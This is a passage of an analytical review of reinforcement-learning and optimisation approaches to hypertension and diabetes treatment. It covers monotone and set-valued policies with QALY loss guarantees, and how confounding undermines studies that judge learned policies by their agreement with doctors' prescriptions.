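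The researchers tested the method on four simulated 45-year-old non-smokers without diabetes, one in each blood-pressure category, and reported the recommendations for the tenth year. With normal pressure, no policy prescribes drugs. With elevated pressure or stage 1 hypertension, the policies give a healthy patient either two half doses or a half dose and a standard dose, and the monotone policies lose at most 0.001 QALYs, or about nine hours. With stage 2 hypertension, the learned policy gives two half doses while the patient is healthy and two standard doses in worse conditions, whereas the optimal policy gives a healthy patient three half doses. The loss reaches 0.007 QALYs, or about two and a half days.

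Marrero and Yi consider a loss of two and a half days negligible in practice. It is small for one patient, but people with stage 2 hypertension gained only nine days over the guideline in Garcia and colleagues' model, which is not a dramatic improvement by the same standard. The four profiles also can't show how the learned policy would perform across a population, an analysis that Marrero and Yi leave to future work.

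### Why the optimum can stop treatment after a stroke

Both studies found that the unconstrained optimal policy can withdraw drugs from the patients at highest risk. In Garcia and colleagues' model, a 45-year-old man with elevated blood pressure or stage 1 hypertension receives one ARB by the tenth year if he has stayed healthy, but no drugs if he has had a heart attack or stroke. In Marrero and Yi's version, treatment stops after a stroke.

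The reward explains this result. A stroke raises the risk of another event, which favours treatment. But the patient also has less to lose from another event, because his quality of life and life expectancy in the model are already lower. The table uses illustrative risks and losses to show how the smaller loss can outweigh the higher risk for a drug that cuts risk by 15% and has a burden of 0.002 QALYs a year.

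| Patient | Yearly risk without drug | Reduction with drug | QALYs lost per event | Yearly gain after drug burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier event | 0.4% | 0.06 points | 8 | +0.0028 |
| Past stroke | 1.0% | 0.15 points | 1 | −0.0005 |
| Past stroke, next event costs more | 1.0% | 0.15 points | 2 | +0.0010 |

The recommendation after a stroke depends heavily on how much harm a further event does in the model, and the model probably understates that harm. It records whether a patient has had a stroke, but not how many. A man who survives a second stroke returns to the "past stroke" condition a year later, with the same quality weight and risk as before, so the model no longer counts any lasting disability from the second stroke.

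Stopping treatment at this point conflicts with clinical practice. The 2017 guideline recommends starting drugs at stage 1 in anyone with cardiovascular disease. Adler and colleagues found no reliable sign that earlier cardiovascular disease changes the relative effect of lowering blood pressure, so the same drug should prevent more events in stroke survivors than in healthy people. The policy also raises an ethical problem because it gives less weight to years lived with a disability, and so protects disabled patients less. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge criticism that QALYs can serve as a rationing tool and may seem dehumanising to patients.

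They also defend the measure by arguing that a program that only minimised heart attacks and strokes might prescribe the maximum permitted dose to everyone. That is a good reason to count the burden of treatment, but it doesn't justify a model in which a second stroke leaves no lasting damage.

For a patient with stage 2 hypertension, the optimal policy in Garcia and colleagues' model continues treatment after a stroke but switches from a beta-blocker to an ACE inhibitor. Of the five drug types, the ACE inhibitor has the smallest expected effect and the smallest burden. The model requires treatment above 150/90, and an optimiser would choose this drug if the reward did not favour the required treatment. The researchers don't give the patient's exact blood pressure, so it is unclear whether this requirement applied.

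### What the ordering repairs

With the ordering in place, the patient with stage 1 hypertension gets one ARB in every health condition other than death. This policy loses less than 0.0001 QALYs, or about 50 minutes of full health. A doctor would find it easier to accept, and it protects stroke survivors better if the trial evidence is right.

The reward has not changed, however, and a policy can satisfy the ordering either by giving more treatment after a stroke or by giving less before one. Garcia and colleagues' main analysis favours giving more afterwards because every patient starts healthy and few have an event, so unwanted treatment after a stroke adds little to the average loss. A sensitivity analysis spread the starting weight evenly over all conditions and years. The ordering still held, but average treatment under the monotone policy in the last year fell from 0.51 to 0.37 drugs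 per person, and the loss from imposing the ordering rose from 18 to 129 QALYs per 100,000.

Another scenario reversed the order of severity, so that patients who had had an event could get no more treatment than healthy ones. The QALYs lost under the monotone policy fell only slightly, from 18.33 to 18.19 per 100,000. The change was probably small because the rule about time forbids any reduction in treatment from one year to the next, so treatment cannot be withdrawn after a stroke even when the severity order is reversed.

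That rule may not suit patients who become frail or whose blood pressure falls too low, since they may need fewer drugs. Garcia and colleagues justify it by noting that doctors rarely reduce or stop blood-pressure drugs, but that doesn't show the practice is good for patients.

### Does the optimised policy beat the guideline?

The optimised policies outperform the guideline within the model. The unconstrained optimum was certain to do at least as well as the guideline, because the researchers optimised and scored it with the same equations. The monotone policies have no such guarantee, but they come so close to the optimum that they were very likely to outperform the guideline too. The comparison favours the guideline in one respect, because where the guideline specifies only a number of drugs, the optimiser chooses the types that gain the most QALYs.

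The comparison is unfair because the researchers, like Marrero and Yi, base the stage 1 rule on ten-year risk alone. The simulated guideline therefore does not treat some people with diabetes or kidney disease whom a doctor following the actual guideline would treat. Part of the stage 1 gain may come from treating these people.

The guideline's writers weighed the strength of trial evidence and made recommendations that doctors could apply to many kinds of patients, rather than trying to maximise discounted QALYs with a burden of 0.002 per drug. A lower score on that measure shows that the guideline differs from the optimum, but a panel could have good reasons for the difference, such as reluctance to give healthy people drugs for decades without direct evidence of benefit.

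This reluctance matters because 89% of the gain comes from people with elevated pressure or stage 1 hypertension. The guideline recommends no drugs for people with elevated pressure, and Garcia and colleagues report that it leaves people in both groups untreated much more often than their policies do. The guideline and the policies therefore differ mainly in whether to start drugs at all.

The 2025 guideline is closer to the optimised policies for stage 1 hypertension because it extends drug treatment to lower-risk patients whose blood pressure stays high. Comparing the policies with the new guideline would probably show a much smaller gain in this group, which accounts for 56% of the total. But the change doesn't independently confirm the model, because the trial used to support it, PREVER-Prevention, showed effects only on markers.

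Neither version of the US guideline recommends starting drugs for people with elevated blood pressure. The best support for treating these people is that the drugs' relative effect in Adler and colleagues' trials didn't clearly depend on starting pressure. A model can therefore reasonably assume that drugs still work at 125 mm Hg, but this finding doesn't establish that the benefit exceeds the burden for a healthy 45-year-old at low risk.

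Testing this directly would take a very large trial. In the model, the optimised policy prevents one event over ten years for every 193 people with elevated blood pressure. If 5% of these people would otherwise have a heart attack or stroke in that time, a trial would need to follow about 53,000 participants for ten years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The lack of such a trial is understandable, but without one, a third of the total gain depends on extrapolation.

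Some models of this kind may also assume drug effects that are too large. If heart attacks make up 70% of events, Chen and Marrero's figures for one standard dose imply a 15% reduction in events. Adler and colleagues' estimate implies about 11% for the same 5.5 mm Hg fall in blood pressure, although their outcome covers a broader set of cardiovascular events. An error of this size would matter most for low-risk patients, because their benefit from treatment is closest to its burden.

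### Calibration and sensitivity analyses

Garcia and colleagues calibrated their model so that fatal and non-fatal events matched national statistics, and an independent clinical researcher checked the calibration. A co-author who is a practising physician helped validate the model of how disease progresses.

Calibration makes the simulated death rates more credible, but it also required judgement. The researchers halved the national rates of fatal events to allow for deaths from repeat events and for overdiagnosis of cardiovascular disease. They estimated risk with the original Pooled Cohort Equations, which probably overestimate it, since the 2025 guideline set a lower treatment threshold when it switched to PREVENT. Matching deaths to national data limits the error in fatal events, but the model may still produce too many non-fatal ones. A model can also reproduce the number of heart attacks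 in the population while overstating how many a drug would prevent.

In sensitivity analyses, Garcia and colleagues changed how they ordered and grouped conditions and treatments, and where patients started. The price of interpretability stayed near 18 QALYs per 100,000 in most of these scenarios. Ranking treatments by their effect on diastolic pressure raised it to 71 for the monotone policy but only to 20 for the class-ordered one, a practical reason to rank groups of treatments. The analyses left out 13 million of the 66.5 million people because at least one calculation for each of them took more than an hour.

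None of the scenarios changed the patients' risk, the drug effects or the burden of treatment. The analyses measured the distance from the optimum rather than the gain over the guideline. They support the claim that sensible ordering loses little compared with the optimum in most settings, but they do not test the 12-day gain. Marrero and Yi list the effects of changing model parameters as future work.

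The net gain from the optimised policy depends on the assumed burden of treatment. Suppose the policy gives everyone with elevated blood pressure one extra drug for all ten years. At about 0.002 QALYs a year, the burden is equivalent to losing roughly three minutes of full health a day, and the average net gain is 20 days. If the burden were equivalent to 12 minutes a day, the average net gain would be zero. This threshold would be higher if the policy gave less extra treatment, and lower for people whose risk is below the group's average. Someone with no side effects might not notice a daily tablet, but 12 minutes a day could underestimate the burden for someone who feels dizzy on standing up.

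## Recommending several acceptable blood-pressure treatments

Two otherwise similar patients may reasonably want different treatments, but an optimal policy gives both the same one. It also switches treatments for tiny gains in expected benefit. Using a version of Garcia and colleagues' simulator, Song and Marrero found that choosing the treatment with the highest expected QALYs at every visit changed a patient's drug combination about four times in ten years. Patients could avoid 1.6 of those changes on average and would lose 0.0023 QALYs, or less than one day of full health. Estimates of the effects of blood-pressure drugs are too imprecise to be sure that such a difference is real.

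In *Set-Valued Policy Learning*, Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026) warn that a single recommendation can be "somewhat arbitrary" when treatments have statistically indistinguishable outcomes. A set-valued policy instead recommends several acceptable treatments and leaves the choice to the doctor and patient.

### Judging a set by its worst choices

In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (2011), Milani Fard and Pineau introduced policies that offer a choice of treatments, and gave two reasons for doing so. A model built from limited data may not show which treatment is best, and even in a perfect model the top few treatments may differ too little to matter medically. A doctor can choose among them using information that the model lacks, such as cost or the patient's view of side effects. Their method covers only treatments that perform almost equally in a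 known model, and they left uncertainty about the model to later work.

Nobody knows in advance which treatment the doctor will pick from a set. Milani Fard and Pineau therefore assume the worst, namely that the doctor's choices at every visit lead to the lowest expected reward the sets allow. If V\*(s) is the value of the best policy from state s, and W(s) is the value under these worst choices, the sets must satisfy

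W(s) ≥ (1 − ε) · V\*(s) for every state s

where ε is a margin chosen in advance. With ε = 0.02, a patient whose best chance of remission is 50% keeps a chance of at least 49%, whatever the doctor picks.

The researchers applied this to a trial in which more than 4,000 people with depression could receive up to four treatments in succession. For those with the mildest symptoms at the second step, the optimal policy recommends only cognitive therapy. With ε = 0.02, the set also includes sertraline, bupropion, and citalopram combined with buspirone. The method treated the model built from the trial data as exact, so the result doesn't establish that the four treatments work equally well.

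Milani Fard and Pineau tested whether recommending a set of options helps people decide, using an online game in which players clicked through Wikipedia looking for pages that contained a target word. Highlighting the words in the recommended set improved scores for three of the four targets reported. For "marriage", the average rose from 1.94 to 2.63 pages in ten attempts. Scores did not improve for the fourth target, on which the computer alone did worse than unaided players. Suggestions may therefore help most when the model is about as good as its user, but a word game is weak evidence about how doctors would use treatment suggestions.

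Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, adapted Q-learning to find such sets without knowing the transition probabilities. Their update rule uses the lowest value among the acceptable treatments at the next visit, where ordinary Q-learning uses the highest value among all treatments:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · min Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

They prove that this converges if rewards are never negative and a patient never returns to an earlier state. The hypertension models meet the second condition when the state includes the year.

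The method also needs good data. In records of 20,940 intensive-care patients with sepsis, half of the states had more than one acceptable treatment at a 5% margin. But for some states, the acceptable treatments included both very high doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) and no treatment at all. Tang and colleagues suggest that patients in those states were so ill that treatment made little difference. Alternatively, doctors may have given the highest doses to the sickest patients, which would hide any benefit.

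### How small losses add up

A simpler way to build a set would be to accept every treatment whose value is close to the best at that visit. But these values are calculated as if the doctor will choose the best treatment at every later visit.

Suppose a patient loses 0.005 QALYs a year by taking drug B instead of the best drug, and the most she should lose in total is 0.03 QALYs, or about 11 days of full health. The table shows her total loss if she takes B from the first year and then switches to the best drug. It uses the usual discount factor of 0.97 and ignores the chance that she dies.

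| Years on drug B | Total loss in QALYs | Days of full health | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.028 | 10 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.032 | 12 | No |
| 10 | 0.044 | 16 | No |

Checking each visit separately would allow drug B every time, because a year on B uses only a sixth of the limit on total loss. To stay within that limit, the program could offer B in the first six years and only the best drug after that. Offering a treatment at one visit can therefore rule it out at another.

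Song and Marrero found the same problem in 244 simulated patients selected to cover a wide range of characteristics. At each visit, they kept every treatment whose simulated value was not significantly worse than that of a reference treatment. Even when the program was given each patient's exact future blood pressure and cholesterol, the worst choices from these sets lost more than 0.03 QALYs for 203 of the 244 patients. For every patient, however, a smaller selection from the same sets kept the loss within this limit and still offered some choice.

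### One guarantee for many forecasts

A patient's future blood pressure is uncertain, so Song and Marrero require the limit to hold under a whole range of forecasts. For each forecast M, let V\*\_M(s) be the value of the best policy if M is correct, and W\_M(s) the value of the worst choices from the recommended sets. The guarantee is

V\*\_M(s) − W\_M(s) ≤ 0.03 for every forecast M and every living state s

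The expected loss is at most 0.03 QALYs compared with the best policy for the correct forecast, whichever forecast that is and however the doctor and patient choose from the sets over ten years. The sets must be the same for every forecast, even though the best policy can differ.

The limit is a fixed number of QALYs, whereas Tang and colleagues prefer a percentage because a fixed loss may matter more to a sick patient than to a healthy one. Their argument is somewhat persuasive for stroke survivors, who have fewer QALYs left to lose. But a 5% margin would allow a healthy person with 18 expected QALYs to lose 0.9 QALYs, nearly a year of full health. The fixed limit is much stricter for most people in the hypertension model.

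The forecasts vary systolic pressure, total cholesterol and HDL cholesterol (the type associated with lower cardiovascular risk). Each factor starts at today's reading, then stays above, below or on its central forecast for the whole ten years. By the tenth year, systolic pressure can typically be about 44 mm Hg above or below the central forecast, so a central forecast of 140 has a range of roughly 96 to 184.

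Song and Marrero divide the range of forecasts into regions and calculate an upper limit on the loss in each, because simulating a sample of forecasts could miss the worst one. They compare treatments under the same forecast, since using different forecasts can overstate the loss greatly. Suppose one treatment is worth x and another x − 0.01, where x is between 0.8 and 1. The second is always worse by exactly 0.01, but subtracting its lowest possible value, 0.79, from the first's highest, 1, gives an apparent loss of 0.21.

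The program starts with a policy that meets the limit. It then tries adding each missing treatment in turn and keeps it only if the enlarged sets still meet the limit. The researchers call the result certified.

With this method, more uncertainty generally means fewer options, because each treatment must be acceptable under every forecast. Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues instead design their sets to grow when the best treatment is less clear. A doctor would need to know which method produced a long list, because a long list from the first means that the choice matters little under any of the forecasts, while one from the second may mean only that the evidence is poor.

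### Results for 32 million adults

Song and Marrero used the same survey records as Garcia and colleagues, representing 66.5 million US adults. For 34.5 million of them, the model never allows any drugs. It doesn't let treatment lower systolic pressure below 120 mm Hg, and even the weakest drug would do that unless the patient starts at about 126 or higher. The other 32.0 million have more than one admissible treatment in at least one health condition and year.

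The limit of 0.03 QALYs comes from research on a health-related quality-of-life scale, where a difference of 0.03 is large enough to matter clinically. Song and Marrero allow a total loss equal to that difference lasting one year, or about 11 days in full health. This is nearly as much as the average gain over the guideline in the earlier study, which was 12 days, so the limit is not especially strict.

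| Result | Share of the 32.0 million adults |
|---|---|
| Certified, with a choice of treatments | 93.6% |
| Certified, with one treatment throughout | 0.7% |
| No policy can meet the limit | 3.4% |
| Unresolved | 2.2% |

The researchers also built sets using only the central forecast and tested them across the full range of forecasts. These sets passed for only 0.2% of adults, partly because the program adds treatments until it has used up much of the permitted loss under the central forecast, which leaves little margin under the others. But the failures were large, with a median worst loss among the rejected sets of 0.30 QALYs, or about 110 days, starting from good health.

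Among the 30.0 million adults with a certified choice, the median patient has an average of 3.45 treatments to choose from across all living conditions and years. The median patient has more than one option in 35 of the 60 combinations of condition and year.

If the central forecast is right, even the worst choices from the certified sets lose an average of only 0.0067 QALYs, or about two and a half days, compared with the best policy. Always choosing the fewest drugs loses about one day compared with the best choices from the sets. Nearly all of these patients (98.4%) could avoid at least one type of drug throughout. Although 95.0% could avoid thiazides, only 15.1% could avoid ARBs, probably because the model treats the slight advantage of ARBs as certain. For someone who can't tolerate an ARB, the certified sets may be less flexible than they first appear.

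### Who is hardest to certify

Certification fails most often for people with moderately high blood pressure and a low risk of heart attack or stroke.

| Group | Adults | Certified with a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic pressure below 140 | 24.26 million | 97.5% |
| Systolic 140–159, yearly risk below 0.5% | 3.34 million | 64.1% |
| Systolic 140–159, yearly risk at least 0.5% | 2.93 million | 97.2% |
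| Systolic 160 or above | 1.49 million | 89.3% |

The researchers proved that no policy can meet the limit for 19.4% of patients in the low-risk group with a systolic pressure of 140–159, and they could not determine whether any policy can for another 13.9%.

Adults for whom no policy can meet the limit need very different treatment under different forecasts. The best policy for them uses an average of 0.95 drugs in years two to ten if blood pressure and cholesterol develop favourably, and 3.47 if they develop unfavourably. For higher-risk adults with a similarly wide range of admissible treatments, the averages are 3.39 and 3.95. A policy with three or four drugs therefore suits the higher-risk adults under most forecasts, but no single plan works for the first group. The first group is also relatively young, with a median age of 46, compared with 52 among adults with a certified choice.

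The problem may be less serious in a clinic. The recommended sets depend on the year and on whether the patient has had a heart attack or stroke, but not on new blood-pressure readings. A doctor would measure the patient's blood pressure each year and could use the reading to rule out many of the original forecasts and recalculate the sets. For a 46-year-old whose future health is uncertain, planning one year at a time makes more sense than fixing ten years of options in advance.

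The number of patients with a certified choice also depended on the amount of uncertainty. In the smaller sample, all 244 patients had one when the researchers halved the range of forecasts. At least 234 had one at the full range, and at least 155 did at double the range. The true number at double the range may be much higher because 82 patients remained unresolved.

### Comparison with the 2017 guideline

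Under the central forecast, the best choices from the certified sets add an average of 0.072 QALYs per person (about 26 days) compared with the 2017 US guideline, and the worst choices add 0.066 (about 24 days). The medians are lower, at 0.042 and 0.036 QALYs, because some patients gain much more than others. The best and worst choices differ by only about two days on average, so most of the gain does not depend on finding the single best treatment.

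These gains cover only the 30.0 million adults with a certified choice, so they look much larger than the 12 days that Garcia and colleagues found. A gain of 0.072 QALYs for each of these adults totals 2.16 million QALYs. Spread over all 66.5 million adults, that is about 3,250 QALYs per 100,000 people, almost the same as the 3,246 that Garcia and colleagues report for their monotone policies. The worst choices give about 2,980 per 100,000.

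Such close agreement is partly luck. The calculation leaves out about 2 million adults who had several admissible treatments but no certified choice, and the two studies use different versions of the risk equation. When choosing drugs for the guideline, Song and Marrero use the combination with the lowest burden, while the earlier study used the most beneficial one. Still, rough agreement was likely because the studies use the same patients, central forecasts and assumed drug effects. The newer result is therefore not independent evidence that the optimised policies would outperform the guideline in real patients.

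The guarantee is more modest than these average gains. The certified choices could do slightly worse than the guideline under some forecasts, but they lose at most 0.03 QALYs compared with it under any forecast in the range.

### Drug response is fixed

The main analysis varies future blood pressure and cholesterol but not the effects of the drugs. In every forecast, a given treatment lowers a patient's pressure by the amount calculated from the central forecast, and the burden of taking it is also fixed. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover patients who respond poorly to a drug or have unusually bad side effects.

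The model also uses the central forecast to determine which treatments are safe enough to offer. If a patient's pressure turns out much lower than expected, a certified treatment could push it below 120, and the QALY calculation doesn't count any falls or fainting that might result. The certificate doesn't protect against this harm, though a doctor would probably notice and reduce the dose.

In an appendix, Song and Marrero allow drug response to vary with the forecast and require every recommended treatment to be admissible under all forecasts. Only one of the 244 patients in the sample has a certified choice, and ten remain unresolved. For the other 233, at least one condition and year has no treatment that is admissible under every forecast.

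This result comes mainly from the model's hard limits, which require drugs above 150/90 and rule them out below a systolic pressure of about 126. When the forecasts for one year include pressures in both ranges, neither giving nor withholding drugs is admissible under every forecast. The analysis excludes these patients before it considers how many QALYs they might lose.

The model in the appendix also leaves out differences between patients in how they respond to the same drug. It recalculates the response from the forecast pressure, using the same formula for everyone. For an ACE inhibitor, the predicted fall in systolic pressure is 8.5 mm Hg for a patient at 154 and 6.5 for a patient at 134. Two patients at 134 both get a predicted fall of 6.5, even if the drug would lower one patient's pressure by 10 and the other's by 3.

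## Agreement with doctors' prescriptions in South Korea and Singapore

Research teams in South Korea and Singapore have learned treatment policies from medical records, which, unlike Song and Marrero's simulator, contain the varied responses of real patients. Both teams judged their policies largely by their agreement with doctors' prescriptions. Both also found that patients did better when their prescriptions matched the policy's recommendations, but this is much weaker evidence for the policies than it seems.

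### The South Korean hypertension model

Oh and colleagues studied people with both hypertension and diabetes. Their policy chooses among 14 prescriptions, each containing one to three drug types: diuretics, ACE inhibitors, ARBs and calcium channel blockers, which relax the blood vessels. Three of the 14 combine an ACE inhibitor with an ARB, which the US guideline advises against.

A patient's state includes heart or kidney complications, age, duration of diabetes, blood pressure and body mass index, but not the drugs the patient already takes. An untreated man with a systolic pressure of 165 can therefore get the same recommendation as a man with the same pressure who already takes three drugs.

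The yearly reward is

R = W · (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)(1 − d₄)(1 − d₅) − C

where W is the money value of one QALY, C is the cost of the drugs, and each d is a deduction for one part of the state. A complication has a deduction of 0.248. A blood pressure of 160/100 or higher has a deduction of 0.278, compared with 0.034 for 120–139/80–89. Lowering pressure from the highest level to the lowest thus raises the QALY part of the reward by about a third, as much as removing a complication would. That is hard to justify for a condition that usually has no symptoms, and it may help explain why the policy recommends two or three drugs more often than doctors do.

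The update rule published by Oh and colleagues has no learning rate, so each new result would replace the old estimate instead of adjusting it slightly. They also write that the program sometimes tries drugs at random, but they don't explain how past records could supply the outcomes of those choices.

Concordance was the share of the 108 states in which the policy recommended the prescription doctors gave most often. It was 85% for men (92 states) and 81% for women (88 states). Concordance can be high even when the policy disagrees with most prescriptions. For example, if doctors gave an ARB to 30% of patients in a state and each other option to fewer, a policy recommending an ARB would count as a match even though 70% of the prescriptions were for something else. The measure also gives a state with ten patients the same weight as one with a thousand.

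Oh and colleagues take higher concordance as a sign of better performance, although a policy that simply copied doctors would score higher than Q-learning. They conclude that Q-learning is superior to their earlier method, which matched doctors in 79% of states for men and 76% for women.

They also report that patients had a supply of their drugs 61–71% of the time on average, and interpret this as compliance with the policy's recommendations. But no patient received a recommendation from the policy, so the figure shows only how regularly patients obtained what their doctors had prescribed.

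Finally, Oh and colleagues grouped patients by how often their prescriptions matched the policy's recommendations. Groups with more matches generally had fewer complications and lower blood pressure, and the researchers conclude that the policy improves treatment. They do not report adjusting for other differences between the groups.

### Three networks in Singapore

*Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Bee and colleagues, 2021) used a much larger set of records on 189,520 people with type 2 diabetes, covering 6.4 million outpatient visits from 2013 to 2018. The researchers trained separate neural networks for blood glucose, blood pressure and cholesterol on 80% of the patients and tested them on the other 36,993. A neural network can estimate the value of each treatment from dozens of measurements without sorting patients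 into a small number of states. These networks also take into account the drugs a patient is already taking.

| Network | Choices | Target used in the test | Concordance, all visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 13 options, such as no change, a higher dose or an added drug | HbA1c below 7% | 43.3% |
| Blood pressure | 16 combinations of four drug groups | Below 140/90 mm Hg | 51.3% |
| Cholesterol | 8 combinations of three drug types | LDL cholesterol below 2.6 mmol/L | 58.9% |

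Rules based on guidelines and expert experience select the candidate treatments before a network ranks them. For example, the rules prevent an increase in metformin when kidney function is poor. Some of the agreement with doctors therefore comes from these rules rather than from learning.

The glucose network earns 1 point if HbA1c is below 7% after three to six months and loses 1 if it isn't. It loses 2 points if the patient has dangerously low blood sugar (hypoglycaemia). At the patient's last visit, it gains 4 points if there has been no complication or death, and otherwise loses 4. The other networks have similar rewards for blood pressure and cholesterol.

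Each visit of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Reaching the next HbA1c target earns 2 points more than missing it. Avoiding a complication earns 8 points more than having one, but only at the last visit, and if that visit is 24 visits away, discounting reduces the difference to 0.64. Training therefore rewards the network more for reaching the next target than for preventing a distant complication.

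To test the policies, Sun and colleagues compared visits where the doctor's prescription matched the policy's top recommendation (concordant visits) with visits where it didn't (discordant visits). For glucose, 178,489 visits had the necessary follow-up, and 44% were concordant. The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome at concordant visits with the odds at discordant ones. The unadjusted ratios can be calculated from the published counts.

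| Outcome | Concordant visits | Discordant visits | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c target reached | 61.4% | 21.5% | 5.8 | 1.73 |
| Blood-pressure target reached | 76.7% | 55.2% | 2.7 | 1.26 |
| Cholesterol target reached | 71.4% | 55.4% | 2.0 | 1.28 |
| Hospital admission for hypoglycaemia | 1.3% | 2.0% | 0.65 | 0.97 |

Adjustment removed most of each association, and the difference in hypoglycaemia was no longer statistically significant.

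### Easy patients and hard patients

A policy can appear to help even when treatment makes no difference. Suppose 100 patients are easy to treat and 100 are hard to treat, and that 80% of the easy patients and 30% of the hard ones reach their target whatever the doctor prescribes. The policy agrees with doctors on 70% of the easy patients and 30% of the hard ones.

| | Easy patients | Hard patients | Total reaching target |
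|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and doctor agree | 56 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 65 of 100 |
| Policy and doctor disagree | 24 of 30 | 21 of 70 | 45 of 100 |

The 20-point gap is due entirely to confounding, because how hard a patient is to treat affects both the chance of agreement and the chance of success. The Singapore records contain a real example of this.

| HbA1c at the visit | Visits | Concordance | Target reached, concordant | Target reached, discordant |
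|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7% | 66,387 | 91% | 72.5% | 67.7% |
| 7–9% | 90,448 | 16% | 27.2% | 21.4% |
| Above 9% | 21,654 | 19% | 14.5% | 6.4% |

The glucose policy and the doctors agreed mainly on patients who had already reached the target. If agreement made no difference within any of the three groups, patients would later be at target after 59.8% of the visits where the policy and doctor agreed and 22.8% of those where they disagreed, simply because of the mix of patients. This mix therefore accounts for 37 points of the 40-point gap between the two kinds of visit.

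To adjust for this, Sun and colleagues first analysed the HbA1c groups separately. Second, they estimated each visit's probability of being concordant from age, HbA1c, blood pressure, kidney function, complications and other factors, then gave more weight to visits whose observed concordance or non-concordance was less likely. In the invented example, a concordant visit by a hard patient would get a weight of 1/0.3 and one by an easy patient 1/0.7. Both rows would then show 55% reaching the target, which correctly indicates no effect. Third, the researchers used regression to correct for any remaining imbalance.

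These methods work only as well as the records capture how hard a patient is to treat. If the records in the example label 80% of easy patients and 80% of hard patients correctly, comparing patients with the same label still leaves a gap of almost 14 points, about two-thirds of the original.

Sun and colleagues note that their records do not show, for example, when a doctor repeats a prescription because the patient is reluctant to change drugs. Missed tablets could also lead a doctor to repeat a prescription. If a patient's HbA1c is 8.5% because she often skips her tablets, the policy may recommend adding a drug, while the doctor keeps the prescription the same and talks to her about the missed tablets. If she keeps skipping them, the visit counts as a disagreement followed by failure, although the extra drug might not have helped.

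The results within HbA1c groups also depend heavily on the adjustment. For patients below 7%, the published counts give an unadjusted odds ratio of 1.26, but the adjusted ratio is 1.79. Adjustment can legitimately strengthen an association, but only 9% of visits in this group were discordant, so a few heavily weighted visits may have strongly influenced the adjusted ratio.

The long-term results are too large for drug choice to explain easily. Sun and colleagues calculated each patient's concordance before a first complication and adjusted for predicted risk. For blood-pressure treatment, their estimate implies that patients with full concordance had 55% lower odds of a heart attack than those with none. Adler and colleagues found an average of 10% fewer major cardiovascular events for each 5 mm Hg reduction in systolic pressure. At that rate, a 55% reduction would require an additional fall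 of about 38 mm Hg. Other differences between the patients probably explain much of the association, and Sun and colleagues state that their study can't establish cause.

Confounding can also enter through the reward. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used records of 44,894 South Korean patients to study policies for choosing drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. With a reward based largely on disability after three months, the learned policy appeared significantly better than the doctors. But disability depends heavily on how severe the stroke was. Rhee therefore predicted each patient's outcome from their condition before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. The estimated gain fell by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. By Rhee's estimate, this correction also removes about a quarter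 of any real treatment effect, which would explain only part of the fall.

The glucose reward in Singapore could cause a similar problem because it reflects the patient's starting condition as well as the treatment. Patients who started below 7% met the target at 72% of later measurements, while those who started above 9% met it at 8% of theirs.

### The same pattern in other studies

Li, Liu and Kang (2026), in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, learned a policy for adjusting Chinese herbal medicine in people with ulcerative colitis, a chronic inflammation of the large bowel. The policy agreed with doctors 29% of the time, less than the roughly one-third expected from choosing among the three treatment intensities at random. Patients were in remission at the next visit in 70.0% of the 1,165 cases where the policy and doctor agreed, compared with 59.6% of the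 2,903 cases where they disagreed.

Li and colleagues warn of confounding by indication, because doctors treat sicker patients differently. They add that concordance may simply identify patients who are better managed in other ways. They still see the gap as a sign that the policy captures useful information, and suggest using it as an effect size for a future trial. They do not report an adjusted gap. How regularly patients took their medication was the strongest predictor of relapse in the study, so it is one plausible explanation for the gap.

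Agreement with a general chatbot's advice was also associated with better outcomes. In *Retrospective comparison of ChatGPT-4 treatment recommendations with real-world physician management*, Gürses, Tezcan and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT-4 to choose first prescriptions for 100 people in Turkey with newly diagnosed hypertension. Their doctors had already prescribed treatment and never saw the advice. A month later, blood pressure was below 140/90 in 72.5% of the 80 patients whose prescriptions matched ChatGPT-4's choices, compared with 40% of the other 20.

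Gürses and colleagues counted an ACE inhibitor plus a diuretic as different from an ARB plus a diuretic, although the two combinations would often work about equally well, so the choice of drug type probably does not explain the whole gap. Some disagreements may have mattered, because among patients whose blood pressure stayed high, the chatbot had recommended two drugs more often than the doctors had prescribed them.

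An obviously bad policy is a useful control. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Mortality was lowest when doctors gave the dose that a learned policy recommended. But the pattern was similar for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never gave treatment. For vasopressors, the three policies' results were indistinguishable. Sicker patients received higher doses and died more often, so any policy that mostly recommended little or no drug looked good.

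Researchers could run the same control on the Singapore records with a policy that never changes a prescription. This policy would probably appear beneficial, because doctors there leave treatment unchanged more often when patients have reached their HbA1c target.

### Agreement with doctors and agreement with guidelines

*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1.3 million visits from the same Singapore registry. Doctors left glucose treatment unchanged at 64.0% of these visits. A policy that always recommended no change would therefore have a concordance of 64.0%, close to the 64.3% achieved by the most concordant of nine learned policies.

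Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side chooses each option. The policy that never changes treatment has a kappa of zero. In *Artificial intelligence versus physician decision-making in acute heart failure*, ChatGPT and doctors agreed on whether to start a beta-blocker in 90% of cases, but kappa was −0.02. Gürses and colleagues report 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.67, although their prescription counts imply about 0.76. Oh and colleagues and Sun and colleagues give only raw agreement.

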